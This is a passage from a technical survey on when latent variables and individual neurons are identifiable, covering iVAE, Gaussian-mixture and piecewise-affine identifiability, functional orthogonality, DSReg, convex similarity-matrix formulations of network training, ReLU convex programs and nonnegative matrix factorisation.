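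Suppose two Gaussian latents have variances that change between segments, so that their cloud is stretched along z₁ in one segment and along z₂ in another. A 45-degree rotation would tilt both clouds and make their coordinates correlated, which violates the model's assumptions. But if only the means change, each segment is a round cloud with its own centre. Rotating all the clouds and centres together gives another valid model, so the data cannot determine the rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception exists.

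Their theorem requires f to be one-to-one and the distributions to vary enough across segments. With n latents whose means and variances both change, it needs at least 2n + 1 segments, or 11 for five latents. The latents are then identifiable up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. In a simulation designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with five latents and 40 segments, iVAE's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true latents, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof.

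### Groups without labels

Wu's theorem covers data from several groups without labels showing which group each observation belongs to. The latents follow a Gaussian mixture, so each draw comes from one of several Gaussians, called components. The map f is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into finitely many regions and applies a different invertible affine rule, or branch, to each. ReLU networks are also piecewise affine, though their pieces need not be invertible. Different latents may produce the same observation, and f may be discontinuous.

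The theorem has three main conditions:

- *Domain contrast.* No affine map except the identity leaves the mixture unchanged. A single Gaussian always fails this. Two Gaussians with equal variances and centres at −1 and 1 fail if their weights are equal, because one can reflect the mixture, but pass if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7.
- *Mechanism contrast.* Every branch has a boundary in the data space where it is the only branch to drop out or the only one to come in.
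- *Interaction contrast.* Each branch turns each component into another Gaussian, and all these Gaussians are different.

The proof divides the data space into regions so that the same set of branches could have produced every observation in a region. Within a region, the data density is a sum of Gaussian densities. Two such sums that agree on any open region agree everywhere and contain the same Gaussians, so two models with the same data distribution must have matching Gaussians. At a boundary beyond which a single branch can no longer produce the data, its Gaussians disappear together, which shows that they belong to the same branch. Comparing them in the two models gives an affine map between the models' latents. Domain contrast then makes this map the same for every branch.

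The map f(z) = |z| shows why the boundaries matter. The equation f(z) = x has two solutions, x and −x, when x is positive, and both disappear when x falls below zero. If z is drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centres at 1 and 3, and weights 0.3 and 0.7, moving the first centre from 1 to −1 doesn't change the distribution of |z|. But the centres are then 4 apart instead of 2, so no affine map that preserves the variances turns one mixture into the other.

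Wu proves identifiability at four levels, each of which includes the conditions of the levels above it:

| Level | Added conditions | What the data distribution determines, up to an affine map |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Interaction contrast in both models, and at least one boundary where a single branch changes | The distribution of the latents |
| Map | Such a boundary for every branch, and domain contrast | The map f |
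| Posterior | None | How likely each latent value is, given an observation |
| Pointwise | f is one-to-one | The latent value behind each observation |

An affine map can include a rotation, so none of these levels identifies individual latents. To identify them, Wu assumes further conditions on the components' covariances, including that the latents are independent within each component. Without labels, two components are generally enough to satisfy domain contrast.

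The conditions for identifying the map hold with probability one if the mixture and the branches are drawn at random and f is not required to be continuous. For continuous maps, which include ReLU networks, this is only a conjecture. The theorem also assumes that x and z have the same number of coordinates and that the distribution of x is known exactly. Identifying the map may take a great deal of data when the mixture is almost symmetric. In one family of examples, the sample size needed to distinguish the true map from a competitor rose from 29 to 29,211 as a measure of the mixture's asymmetry fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

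### Restricting the map's derivatives

The result in the last row of the table of latents and maps follows from the same kind of argument as Nelson and colleagues' theorem about hidden layers. If two maps that preserve small distances produce the same data, their latents differ only by a rotation and a shift, and linear ICA can find the rotation.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a weaker restriction called functional orthogonality. Each column of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f, shows how the data change when one latent increases slightly. The columns must be orthogonal at every point but can have any length. The hidden rotation of the uniform square usually violates this restriction. For example, at the data point (0.9, 0.5), small changes in the two new latents move the data in directions about 130 degrees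 apart.

Orthogonality does not rule out an ordinary rotation, so for independent latents the theorem still requires that at most one be Gaussian. For dependent latents, it requires every combination of values to be possible. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. Its position can be described in Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or polar coordinates (r, θ). Both give orthogonal columns, so which one the condition selects depends on the positions the ball can occupy. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the greatest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, so the condition selects Cartesian coordinates. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select polar coordinates.

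A further technical condition concerns how the column directions of two candidate maps differ. If this difference varies, the variation must be visible when the latents are changed one at a time. The condition is hard to check because it concerns pairs of models rather than a single trained network.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, networks built to be invertible, on synthetic data with three, six or nine latents. Flows trained without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data but did not recover the latents, while those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the latents were dependent.

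Functional orthogonality may also explain why VAEs with a Gaussian prior sometimes disentangle latents. Their encoder usually gives each coordinate independent Gaussian uncertainty, which earlier work had shown to favour orthogonal columns. When Simon and colleagues used a more flexible distribution instead, the average score on one measure of disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 for images of 3D shapes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 for simple 2D shapes. The change may have affected training in other ways, but the prior stayed the same, so the prior alone can't explain the higher scores.

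### Using the pattern of dependencies

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation when the latents are all Gaussian. It starts from LeJEPA, which trains an encoder without a decoder to give similar representations to related observations, such as consecutive video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of representations close to a standard Gaussian. Earlier work by Klindt and others assumes that the true state z is a standard Gaussian and that the next state is ρz plus fresh Gaussian noise, with ρ strictly between 0 and 1. The optimal encoders are then exactly those that output a rotation of z.

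DSReg searches these rotations for the one with the fewest dependencies between latents and observed features. For example, suppose position affects features 1 and 2 and colour affects feature 3, for three dependencies in total. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent affects all three features, making six. Zheng and colleagues call the set of features a latent affects its footprint. If no two footprints are identical, minimising the count recovers the latents up to order and sign. One footprint may contain another, as when lighting affects every feature and position only some. But if two latents affect exactly the same features, rotating them leaves the count unchanged.

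The proof also requires that dependencies do not cancel. If a feature equals z₁ + z₂, it depends on two latents, but after a 45-degree rotation it depends on only one, so the rotated latents can look simpler than the true ones. The no-cancellation requirement excludes every linear map in which two latents affect the same feature.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the dependencies without a decoder, by fitting local linear regressions of the features on the representation. They then minimise the sum of the dependencies' absolute sizes, which is easier to optimise than the number of dependencies. The theorem covers only the number, and the two criteria can favour different rotations.

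In synthetic tests, DSReg recovered the latents almost perfectly whenever their footprints differed. When two latents had identical footprints, it found the plane containing them but not the latents themselves. On encoders trained on pixels, it did as well as a rotation fitted with access to the true latents, while three standard methods, including a linear ICA algorithm, left the latents mixed. It did worse on a set of simple shapes where the LeJEPA representation was only partly a linear function of the latents. All of these tests used simulated or rendered worlds.

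### A convergence proof that leaves the rotation in place

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a conjecture that the representations of different models converge as the models grow. An October 2026 paper offered a proof of it for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes LeJEPA, arguing that the representations of trained models agree up to one rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) objects to the proof's premise that the best encoders are unique up to rotation.

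The paper treats each training pair as two observations of one scene and assumes that each observation determines the scene's state. Any encoder that computes a function of the state therefore gives both observations the same representation and has zero prediction loss. The only other requirement is that the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. With three equally likely states and one coordinate, an encoder with the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0 is optimal, and so is one with the values 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. These two encoders are uncorrelated with each other, and changing the sign of one does not bring them closer. With 60 states and eight coordinates, the optimal encoders form a 436-dimensional set, whereas the rotations of a single encoder form a 28-dimensional set.

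Li does not dispute the theorem's logic. If the pairs can join different states, as the paper's formal definition permits, the premise may hold. The LeJEPA theorem avoids the problem this way because ρ is less than 1. But some of the paper's experiments use captions, which describe only part of an image, so they fall outside its theorem's assumptions for another reason. Li still accepts these experiments as evidence that better training pairs lead to better alignment.

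When two models with eight coordinates differ only by a rotation, their representations of the same eight inputs are generally enough to determine that rotation. The comparison does not show which axes are right, because rotating both models together leaves every comparison unchanged, regardless of the number of inputs. Determining this shared rotation requires further information, such as known differences in the shapes of the latents' distributions.

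### When the conditions hold only approximately

Many of these theorems' conditions concern the process that generated the data, which nobody observes directly. One can check whether the Gaussians in a fitted model are distinct, as Wu's interaction contrast requires, and look for boundaries where a single branch changes. But Wu notes that no training objective can supply a property the true process lacks. If a dataset lacks some combination of latents, one can't tell from the dataset whether that combination is impossible or just rare.

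Universal approximation makes small violations of a model's assumptions more serious. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) considers maps that rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Such a map leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged but may scramble the latents nonlinearly. Earlier work had proved that continuous, one-to-one piecewise affine maps of Gaussian latents are identifiable up to linear maps, which excludes these swirls. But a piecewise affine map can approximate a swirl as closely as desired, producing data almost indistinguishable from unscrambled data. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data from such an approximation and trained a VAE on them, starting from the correct map. Training moved the VAE away from that map to a simple rotation of the data.

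Wu's theorem also concerns piecewise affine maps. Wu proves that if the models have limited complexity and satisfy the conditions by a fixed margin, nearly equal data distributions imply nearly equal maps and latents, up to one rotation. The proof gives no rate, so it does not show how close the distributions must be.

Maps that almost preserve small distances are more robust. Buchholz and Schölkopf use a result from the mathematics of elastic materials that a map is close to a single rotation and shift if its derivative at every point is close to some rotation, even if that rotation varies from point to point. Among the models that fit the data, they choose the one that best preserves small distances, and then apply linear ICA. If Θ, which measures how far the true map is from preserving small distances, is small enough, the average correlation between the true and recovered latents is at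 least 1 − CΘ², where C does not depend on the map. Halving Θ cuts the possible loss of correlation to a quarter. But the latents must still be exactly independent and non-Gaussian, and finding the best model is a nonconvex problem, hard to solve in practice.

Having many observed variables can also make an unidentifiable model almost identifiable. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) study questionnaires with p yes-or-no questions, where the probability of a "yes" depends on a weighted sum of hidden traits. If the traits can have any distribution, then for almost every choice of weights, slightly different weights and another trait distribution produce exactly the same pattern of answers. Under regularity conditions, however, the difference between any two such sets of weights is at most a constant times exp(−c(log p)²), which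 shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. They measure this difference using the dot products of the questions' weight vectors, which rotations do not change. Adding questions therefore reduces the other ambiguity in the weights but does not determine their rotation.

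## Turning network training into a convex problem over similarities

A network and all its rotated versions share the same representational similarity matrix Q, which contains the dot products between hidden vectors. For several kinds of network, describing the network by Q instead of its weights also makes training a convex problem.

### What convexity guarantees

In a convex problem, we minimize a convex function over a convex set, and every local minimum is global. To see why, suppose x is a local minimum but some point y has a lower value. The chord from x to y slopes downwards, and the function never rises above it. Points arbitrarily close to x therefore have lower values than x, so x isn't a local minimum.

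Strict convexity also guarantees that there is at most one minimum, since the function would be lower at the midpoint of two minima than at either of them. If a function is convex but not strictly convex, every point between two minima is also a minimum, so the minima form a convex set, which may be a single point, a segment or something larger. Neither kind of convexity guarantees that a minimum exists. For example, eˣ is strictly convex but has no minimum.

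Many convex problems are strictly convex only in some directions. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² is minimized wherever x₁ + x₂ = 0, so x₁ and x₂ can vary between minima but their sum can't. More generally, suppose an objective adds a strictly convex function of some quantity to other convex terms, and that quantity depends linearly on the unknowns. Then the quantity is the same at every minimum, because if it differed between two minima, the objective would be lower at their midpoint.

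### Averaging networks and averaging similarities

Training is not convex in the weights and activities, because averaging two networks that differ only in the order of their units can produce the wrong output, as it did for the two copies of the absolute-value network. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives an example with two hidden units whose activities equal the two target numbers. If the target is (3, 1), the hidden vector is (3, 1) in one network and (1, 3) in the other, but the averaged network outputs (2, 2).

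The two networks have the same Q, so averaging their similarity matrices changes nothing. When two networks have different similarity matrices, the average is still the similarity matrix of a network, one that contains the hidden units of both with all their activities divided by √2. For example, one network might have a separate unit for each of two inputs, and another might have a single unit that responds equally to both. The combined network then has the hidden vectors (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.5, halfway between 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

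This construction keeps nonnegative activities nonnegative, since dividing by √2 doesn't change their sign. ReLU units also remain ReLU units, because we can scale their activities by dividing their incoming weights and biases by √2. But the combined network needs more units.

### Writing the costs in terms of Q

Dorrell and colleagues build on a 2018 paper by Sengupta and others, which used similarity matrices to make one particular model of neural activity convex. Their own simplest problem concerns a network with hidden vectors h₁, …, h_N for N inputs. A linear readout W must produce the correct target from each hidden vector, and all activities must be nonnegative. The problem is to minimise

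(‖h₁‖² + … + ‖h_N‖²)/N + λ‖W‖².

In a model of the brain, the first term represents the energy that neurons use to fire, and the second represents the resources needed to maintain connections.

The activity cost is the trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by N, because ‖hᵢ‖² is the ith diagonal entry of Q. This is linear in Q and therefore convex.

The weight penalty is simplest for one input with a single target y. If the hidden vector has squared length q, the smallest readout that produces y has squared length y²/q. The objective, q + λy²/q, is strictly convex for positive q. With y = 3 and λ = 1, its only minimum is at q = 3. If activities could be negative, a single unit could reach this minimum with an activity of √3 or −√3, and two units could reach it at any point on the circle where q = 3.

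With several inputs and an invertible Q, each output contributes yᵀQ⁻¹y to the weight cost, where y now lists that output's targets for all the inputs. This is convex because it equals the largest value of

2v·y − vᵀQv

over all vectors v. For any fixed v, this expression is linear in Q, and the maximum of a collection of linear functions is convex. Dorrell and colleagues use a more general theorem that also covers matrices without an inverse, provided a linear readout can still produce the targets. They prove that the matrices that allow this form a convex set.

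Finally, the activities must be nonnegative. Q is completely positive if it is the matrix of dot products of some nonnegative vectors. The side-by-side construction shows that completely positive matrices form a convex set. With five or more inputs, some similarity matrices have no negative entries but are still not completely positive, because no rotation makes all the coordinates of their vectors nonnegative, even if we add extra dimensions.

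### The networks this covers

Sums of convex functions are convex, and so are intersections of convex sets. One can therefore combine costs and constraints from a list, as long as each is convex in Q. Dorrell and colleagues obtain these problems, among others:

| Network or model | What the problem penalises |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Input weights, readout weights and squared error |
| Autoencoder with affine layers and nonnegative activities | Activities, input weights and readout weights |
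| Any nonlinear encoder with an affine readout and nonnegative activities | Activities and readout weights |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units | A measure of total activity, readout weights and squared error |
| Nonnegative similarity matching, a model of neurons that fire at particular places | Mismatch between the similarities of the inputs and those of the activities |

The ReLU row includes a version of the sparse autoencoder, a wide one-layer network that rebuilds another network's activities from a few active features at a time. Sparse autoencoders commonly penalise the sum of their activities, which is not a function of Q. If we replace a unit of activity 1 with two units of activity about 0.71 each, Q stays the same but the sum rises to about 1.41. Dorrell and colleagues instead add up each unit's activity over all inputs, square the total and sum these squares over the units. For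 nonnegative activities, this is the sum of all the entries of Q. Their formula for the penalty on the input weights applies only when the activities are an affine function of the input, so the ReLU problem leaves these weights unpenalised.

The sum of Gᵢⱼ·exp(Qᵢⱼ) over all pairs of inputs is convex in Q if all the entries of the matrix G are nonnegative. They list this sum as convex if G is positive definite, but that condition is not enough. A positive definite matrix can have negative entries, and a negative G₁₂ makes the sum a concave function of Q₁₂.

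### When to use ON and OFF neurons

Some neurons in the retina come in pairs that encode the same variable in opposite directions. The ON neuron responds when the variable is above some level, and the OFF neuron responds when it is below. Other variables in the brain have only one channel. Sterling and Laughlin conjectured that whether a variable has one channel or two depends on its sparsity, meaning how often it is zero. Dorrell and colleagues use their convex problem to derive the exact sparsity threshold between the two cases.

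Let I be a variable whose smallest value is 0. The network must encode it in nonnegative activities from which an affine readout recovers I exactly, at the lowest total cost of activities and readout weights. The conditions for an optimum allow only two kinds of response:

ON = α₊·max(0, I − b) and OFF = α₋·max(0, b − I).

With b = 0 there is only an ON channel. Its activity is αI and its readout weight is 1/α, so the cost is α²·⟨I²⟩ + λ/α², where ⟨ ⟩ denotes a mean. The minimum cost over α is 2√λ·√⟨I²⟩.

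Now raise b slightly above 0. The ON neuron's activity falls, which saves about 2√λ·b·⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩. But an OFF neuron must now respond when I = 0, which adds about 2√λ·b·√Prob(I = 0). Splitting therefore costs more than it saves if

Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩.

This comparison covers only small b, but the problem is convex in Q, so a locally optimal Q is also globally optimal. The threshold doesn't depend on λ or on the units of I.

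Suppose I is zero with probability q and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Then ⟨I⟩ = (1 − q)/2 and ⟨I²⟩ = (1 − q)/3, so the right-hand side is ¾(1 − q). The OFF channel disappears when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Minimising the cost over b for different values of q gives:

| Probability that I = 0 | Best b | Saving from the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 11% |
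| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 3/7 or more | 0 | None |

In numerical simulations, Dorrell and colleagues also found that the OFF neuron's range shrank as they made the variable sparser, reaching zero at the predicted threshold. The result fits the contrast between the retina, where activity is dense, and the cortex, where it is often sparse. It assumes that squared activity and squared readout weights are the right quantities to penalize.

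### What makes the optimal Q unique

Dorrell and colleagues say that convexity guarantees that their ON-OFF solution is unique. Convexity guarantees only that no other solution costs less. If I is 0 or 1 with equal probability and λ = 2, all these codes have a cost of 2:

| Code | Activities when I = 0 | Activities when I = 1 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON only | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0.71·ON |
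| OFF only | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) | 1 − 0.71·OFF |
| Both | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | ½ + ½·ON − ½·OFF |

No code has a lower total cost. If the squared lengths of the two hidden vectors sum to s, the activity cost is s/2. Because the vectors are nonnegative, the squared distance between them is at most s, so the weight cost is at least 2/s. The total cost is therefore at least s/2 + 2/s, which is never below 2. The diagonal of Q is (0, 2) for the first code, (2, 0) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. Every mixture of the first two is also optimal. This example lies exactly on the sparsity threshold, since both sides of the inequality equal ½.

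Uniqueness therefore has to come from something else. The combined cost of squared error and readout weights is not strictly convex in Q, although *Convex Efficient Coding* claims in its appendix that it is. The proof finds that the second derivative of the cost in a direction S is a positive multiple of Tr[CᵀA⁻¹C], where A⁻¹ is positive definite and C is the product of S with another matrix. This trace is zero when C is zero, which can happen even when S is not zero. For example, adding a hidden unit whose activity is uncorrelated with both the targets and the other units changes Q but not this cost.

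The argument for the nonnegative autoencoder is stronger. Its activities have the form h = Wx + b, and the decoder must recover x exactly. In suitable coordinates, the penalty on the decoder's weights is Tr[(WᵀW)⁻¹], which is strictly convex in WᵀW, just as 1/q is strictly convex for positive q. Because WᵀW depends linearly on Q, every optimal autoencoder must have the same WᵀW. This determines W up to rotation, but not yet the offset b or the individual neurons. For their more general theorem about single neurons, Dorrell and colleagues assume that the problem is strictly convex in Q.

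### An earlier convex problem for ReLU networks

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, had already found a convex form of ReLU training using a different method. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, trained on squared error with weight decay (a penalty on the squares of all the weights). The unknowns in their convex problem are a version of the weights, not similarities.

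A ReLU unit is active on some training inputs and inactive on the rest. As long as this activation pattern stays the same, the unit's activities on the training data are a linear function of its incoming weights. Pilanci and Ergen list every pattern a unit could have on the data. For each pattern, they introduce a vector v for units that add to the output and a vector w for units that subtract from it, and they require each vector to produce that pattern. These requirements are linear inequalities, and the network's predictions are linear in these vectors.

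Weight decay becomes the sum of the lengths of these vectors. A unit's contribution to the output depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. For a given product, the weight decay ½(‖u‖² + α²) is smallest when the incoming vector u and the outgoing weight α have equal size, and it then equals ‖u‖·|α|.

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with one training input, x = 1, with target 1. A network with one unit has the loss

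(1 − α·ReLU(u))² + ½(u² + α²).

The convex version is (1 − v + w)² + v + w, with v and w nonnegative. Its minimum is 0.75, at v = ½ and w = 0. This corresponds to u = α ≈ 0.71 in the original problem, which has the same loss.

Pilanci and Ergen prove that the two problems have the same minimum if the network has enough hidden units, and n + 1 units are always enough for n training inputs. The number of patterns can make the convex problem hard to solve. For networks without biases, 100 inputs in two dimensions allow at most 200 patterns, but in ten dimensions they can allow about 3.8 trillion. Computing time is polynomial in the number of inputs for a fixed dimension but exponential in the dimension, and no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (2020) extends the approach to networks with several outputs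 and finds that computing time depends on the number of inputs and the dimension in a similar way.

One can also solve the problem using only a random sample of the patterns, which Pilanci and Ergen report often works better than backpropagation. Wang and colleagues prove that any point where ordinary training can settle, meaning the loss has no downhill direction to first order, corresponds to a global optimum of the convex problem restricted to some of the patterns. Training can therefore stop at a poor solution because the network lacks a useful pattern, even though its weights are optimal for the patterns it has.

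### The set of optimal ReLU networks

The objective in this problem is convex but not always strictly convex, so it can have more than one optimal solution. Wang and colleagues show how to construct every optimal network from these solutions. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes the shape of the solution set. All the optimal solutions make the same predictions on the training data, because squared error is strictly convex in the predictions. For each pattern and sign, the direction of the weight vector is also fixed and only its length can vary, so the solutions form a polyhedron, a set with flat faces.

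Each pattern that is active in at least one solution contributes a vector of predictions on the training data. The convex solution is unique exactly when these vectors are linearly independent. The original network is then unique up to reordering its units and splitting a unit into several that point in the same direction.

A small example shows how uniqueness can fail. Six inputs lie at the corners of a regular hexagon, at distance 1 from the centre, and every target is 1. One network has three ReLU units without biases, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point to alternate corners. Its output is the sum of the units' activities, which is 1 at every corner. A second network, with units pointing to the other three corners, gives the same outputs. Both have a weight cost of 3, the lowest possible for fitting the targets, because a unit with a weight cost of 1 adds at most 2 to the sum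 of the six outputs, which has to be 6.

Weight decay shrinks both networks' outputs slightly and equally, and both remain optimal, as do all mixtures of the two. The two networks aren't reorderings of each other, and their similarity matrices differ. Before the shrinkage, the hidden vector for the first corner has a squared length of 1 in one network and 0.5 in the other. The networks still compute the same function everywhere, because the three weight vectors in each add up to zero.

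In other cases, optimal networks compute different functions. Mishkin and Pilanci searched the sets of optimal networks for ten small classification datasets. On four datasets, the best and worst networks they found differed in test accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. On one of these, about horses with colic, accuracy ranged from 59 to 85 per cent. They used the test data to find the best networks, so these results show how much optimal networks can vary, not the accuracy achievable in practice.

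Weight decay can't distinguish these networks, since they all have the same total squared weight. Mishkin and Pilanci suggest also minimising the sum of squared lengths of the vectors in the convex problem. That sum is strictly convex, so minimising it selects one solution. In the hexagon example, the solution is the network that uses all six directions equally. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows that the shape of the set of optimal networks also depends on width, and that the way its parts connect changes abruptly as width varies.

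### Width and computing time

The similarity approach also needs wide networks. With one hidden unit and two inputs, the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a similarity matrix of rank 1. The average of these two matrices has rank 2, so no single unit can produce it, and the set of possible matrices is not convex.

Dorrell and colleagues assume that there are more units than inputs. This is enough to produce every similarity matrix if activities can be negative, but nonnegative activities may require many more units. Drew, Johnson and Loewy conjectured that n inputs never need more than about n²/4 units. For five inputs the conjectured limit is six units, and *New results on the cp rank and related properties of co(mpletely)positive matrices* (2013) describes this case as proved. For large n the conjectured limit is too low. Lavi (2026) proves in *A linear gap for the maximal cp-rank*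 that the worst case grows like n²/2. For 100 inputs, the known upper bound is 5,046 units.

These are worst cases, and an optimal Q may need far fewer units. If the best solution for a very wide network uses only ten units, it is also the best solution for any network with at least ten. Dorrell and colleagues use this to extend their autoencoder result to networks with only one more unit than latents. For other problems, they suggest replacing the limit on the number of units with a limit on the sum of Q's singular values. For a similarity matrix, this sum equals the trace, so the new limit would apply to total activity.

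The problem is convex in Q but still hard to solve, because a standard convex solver has to check whether a proposed Q is allowed, and deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Dorrell and colleagues therefore use convexity to prove that solutions are optimal, not to train networks. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) rewrites the training of infinitely wide ReLU networks as a convex problem over completely positive matrices, which has the same difficulty. The paper replaces the hard condition with a looser one that a computer can check in polynomial time. The resulting classifiers had competitive test accuracy on a range of tasks, but a solution of the looser problem may not solve the original one.

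## How nonnegative activity fixes individual neurons

Describing a network by its similarity matrix Q can make training convex, but Q doesn't determine what individual neurons respond to, because every rotation of the activities gives the same Q. For example, if one neuron responds only to faces and another only to houses, rotating their activities by 45 degrees gives two neurons that each respond to both, but one of them has a negative activity for faces or for houses. Neurons in the brain can't have negative firing rates, and ReLU units can't have negative activities, so this rotation is impossible for both.

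### Two neurons, then three

Suppose two neurons respond to two inputs with the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1). Even a small rotation makes one of these activities negative. The only rotation or reflection that keeps them all nonnegative, other than leaving them unchanged, is swapping the two neurons.

Nonnegativity constrains the activities (2, 1) and (1, 2) less. Each vector is 26.6 degrees from its nearest axis, so we can rotate both together by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction without making any activity negative. Rotating them clockwise by the full 26.6 degrees gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), which have the same lengths as before and the same dot product, 4. The second neuron's response to the first input falls from 1 to 0.

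Two neurons are fixed if each is silent on some input that activates the other, since this puts an activity vector on each axis. With three neurons, the allowed region has three walls, on each of which one neuron's activity is zero, and having a vector on every wall is not enough. For example, a round cone centered on the direction (1, 1, 1) and just wide enough to reach the walls touches them along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It can turn freely about its axis without leaving the region. If three inputs produce these activities, a half turn changes (1, 1, 0) to (⅓, ⅓, 1⅓), and the other two vectors change in the same way. Before the turn, each neuron responds equally to two inputs and not to the third. Afterwards, each responds to all three, four times as strongly to one as to each of the others.

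The activities must therefore spread further towards the corners of the region. The table shows four sets of inputs, each containing every reordering of the vector shown.

| Activity vectors | Do their nonnegative combinations include the whole round cone? | Rotations that keep them nonnegative, besides reorderings |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | No | Many, including every turn about (1, 1, 1) |
| (2, 1, 0) | Yes, but only just | A half turn about (1, 1, 1) |
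| (3, 1, 0) | Yes, with room to spare | None |
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes, and the rest of the region too | None |

For the vectors in the second row, the half turn replaces every activity z with 2 − z. Each neuron then has zero activity on the inputs that used to activate it most, but Q stays the same. For the vectors in the third row, the half turn would change an activity of 3 to −⅓, which the nonnegativity constraint rules out. The constraint therefore fixes the neurons, even though every input activates two of them.

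### The scattering condition

With r neurons, the round cone C contains the vectors x for which

x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1)·‖x‖.

The sufficiently scattered condition has two parts. First, the nonnegative combinations of the activity vectors must include all of C. Second, any vector of length 1 whose entries add up to 1, and whose dot product with every activity vector is nonnegative, must lie along an axis. The second part rules out cases like (2, 1, 0), where (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) meets these requirements but doesn't lie along an axis.

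Take a rotation O that keeps all activities nonnegative, and let o be one of its rows. The corresponding new neuron has activity o·h, so o has a nonnegative dot product with every activity vector h, and therefore with every vector in C. The entries of o must then add up to at least ‖o‖, which is 1. A rotation also preserves the length of (1, …, 1), so the squares of the r row sums add up to r. Since each row sum is at least 1, each must be exactly 1. By the second part of the condition, every row then lies along an axis, so O only reorders the neurons.

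The nonnegativity condition comes from nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a data matrix X by a product WH of two matrices without negative entries. If the columns of X are photographs of faces, the columns of W are images of parts, and H gives the amount of each part in each photograph. Lee and Seung made the method popular in 1999 by showing that it found noses, ears and eyes. Without constraints, any invertible matrix could mix the columns of W, and applying its inverse to H would leave the product unchanged, as with the layers of a linear network.

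In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden showed that the parts are never unique if every entry of the data is positive. For example, if the parts are single pixels, one can add a faint uniform grey to each part and still build every image from nonnegative amounts. They also proved that if the data fill C, only one set of nonnegative parts can produce them. Their result doesn't need the second part of the scattering condition, because the alternative parts must be nonnegative. Rotating the axes about (1, 1, 1) gives vectors with negative entries, which can't be images. This restriction doesn't apply when hidden activities are rotated, because only the activities have to be nonnegative.

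Donoho and Stodden tested a related theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position. The torso appears in every drawing, which violates the theorem's assumptions, and faint copies of it showed up in several recovered parts.

Many methods had relied on a stronger condition called separability, under which each part must occur alone somewhere in the data. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, give the example of satellite images in which some pixels show a single material. The vector (1, 0, 0) and its reorderings satisfy separability, while (3, 1, 0) and its reorderings satisfy only the scattering condition. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2013), in *NMF revisited*, also studied the symmetric problem of finding a nonnegative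 matrix H with a given HᵀH, which is how neurons are recovered from Q. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits Huang with the result that a factorisation is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered. It then shows that one scattered factor is enough if the other has full rank and one chooses the factorisation whose parts enclose the smallest volume.

*Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (Tatli and Erdogan, 2022) extends the idea to other regions with flat sides. It replaces C with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. For a square with sides of length 2, this is a disc of radius 1. The convex hull of the latent vectors must contain the disc and may touch its edge only where the square does. Among the factorisations that keep the latent vectors in the square, the method chooses the one whose latent vectors are most spread out. The latent vectors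 are then unique up to order and sign. All these conditions are sufficient for uniqueness, but not necessary.

### Range matters more than independence

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a network trained to use little energy gives each latent variable, or source, its own neurons. The network encodes the sources s as nonnegative activities h = Ws + b, from which an affine readout must recover s exactly. Training minimises the mean squared activity plus λ times the sum of all squared weights. Earlier work had shown that if the sources are statistically independent, each neuron in the best code responds to at most one source.

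Suppose two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, have mean 0 and each ranges from −1 to 1. A separate code uses s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed code uses (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, plus offsets that keep them nonnegative. Both codes have the same weight penalty and the same total variance in their activities. They differ only in their squared offsets, which add up to 2 for the separate code.

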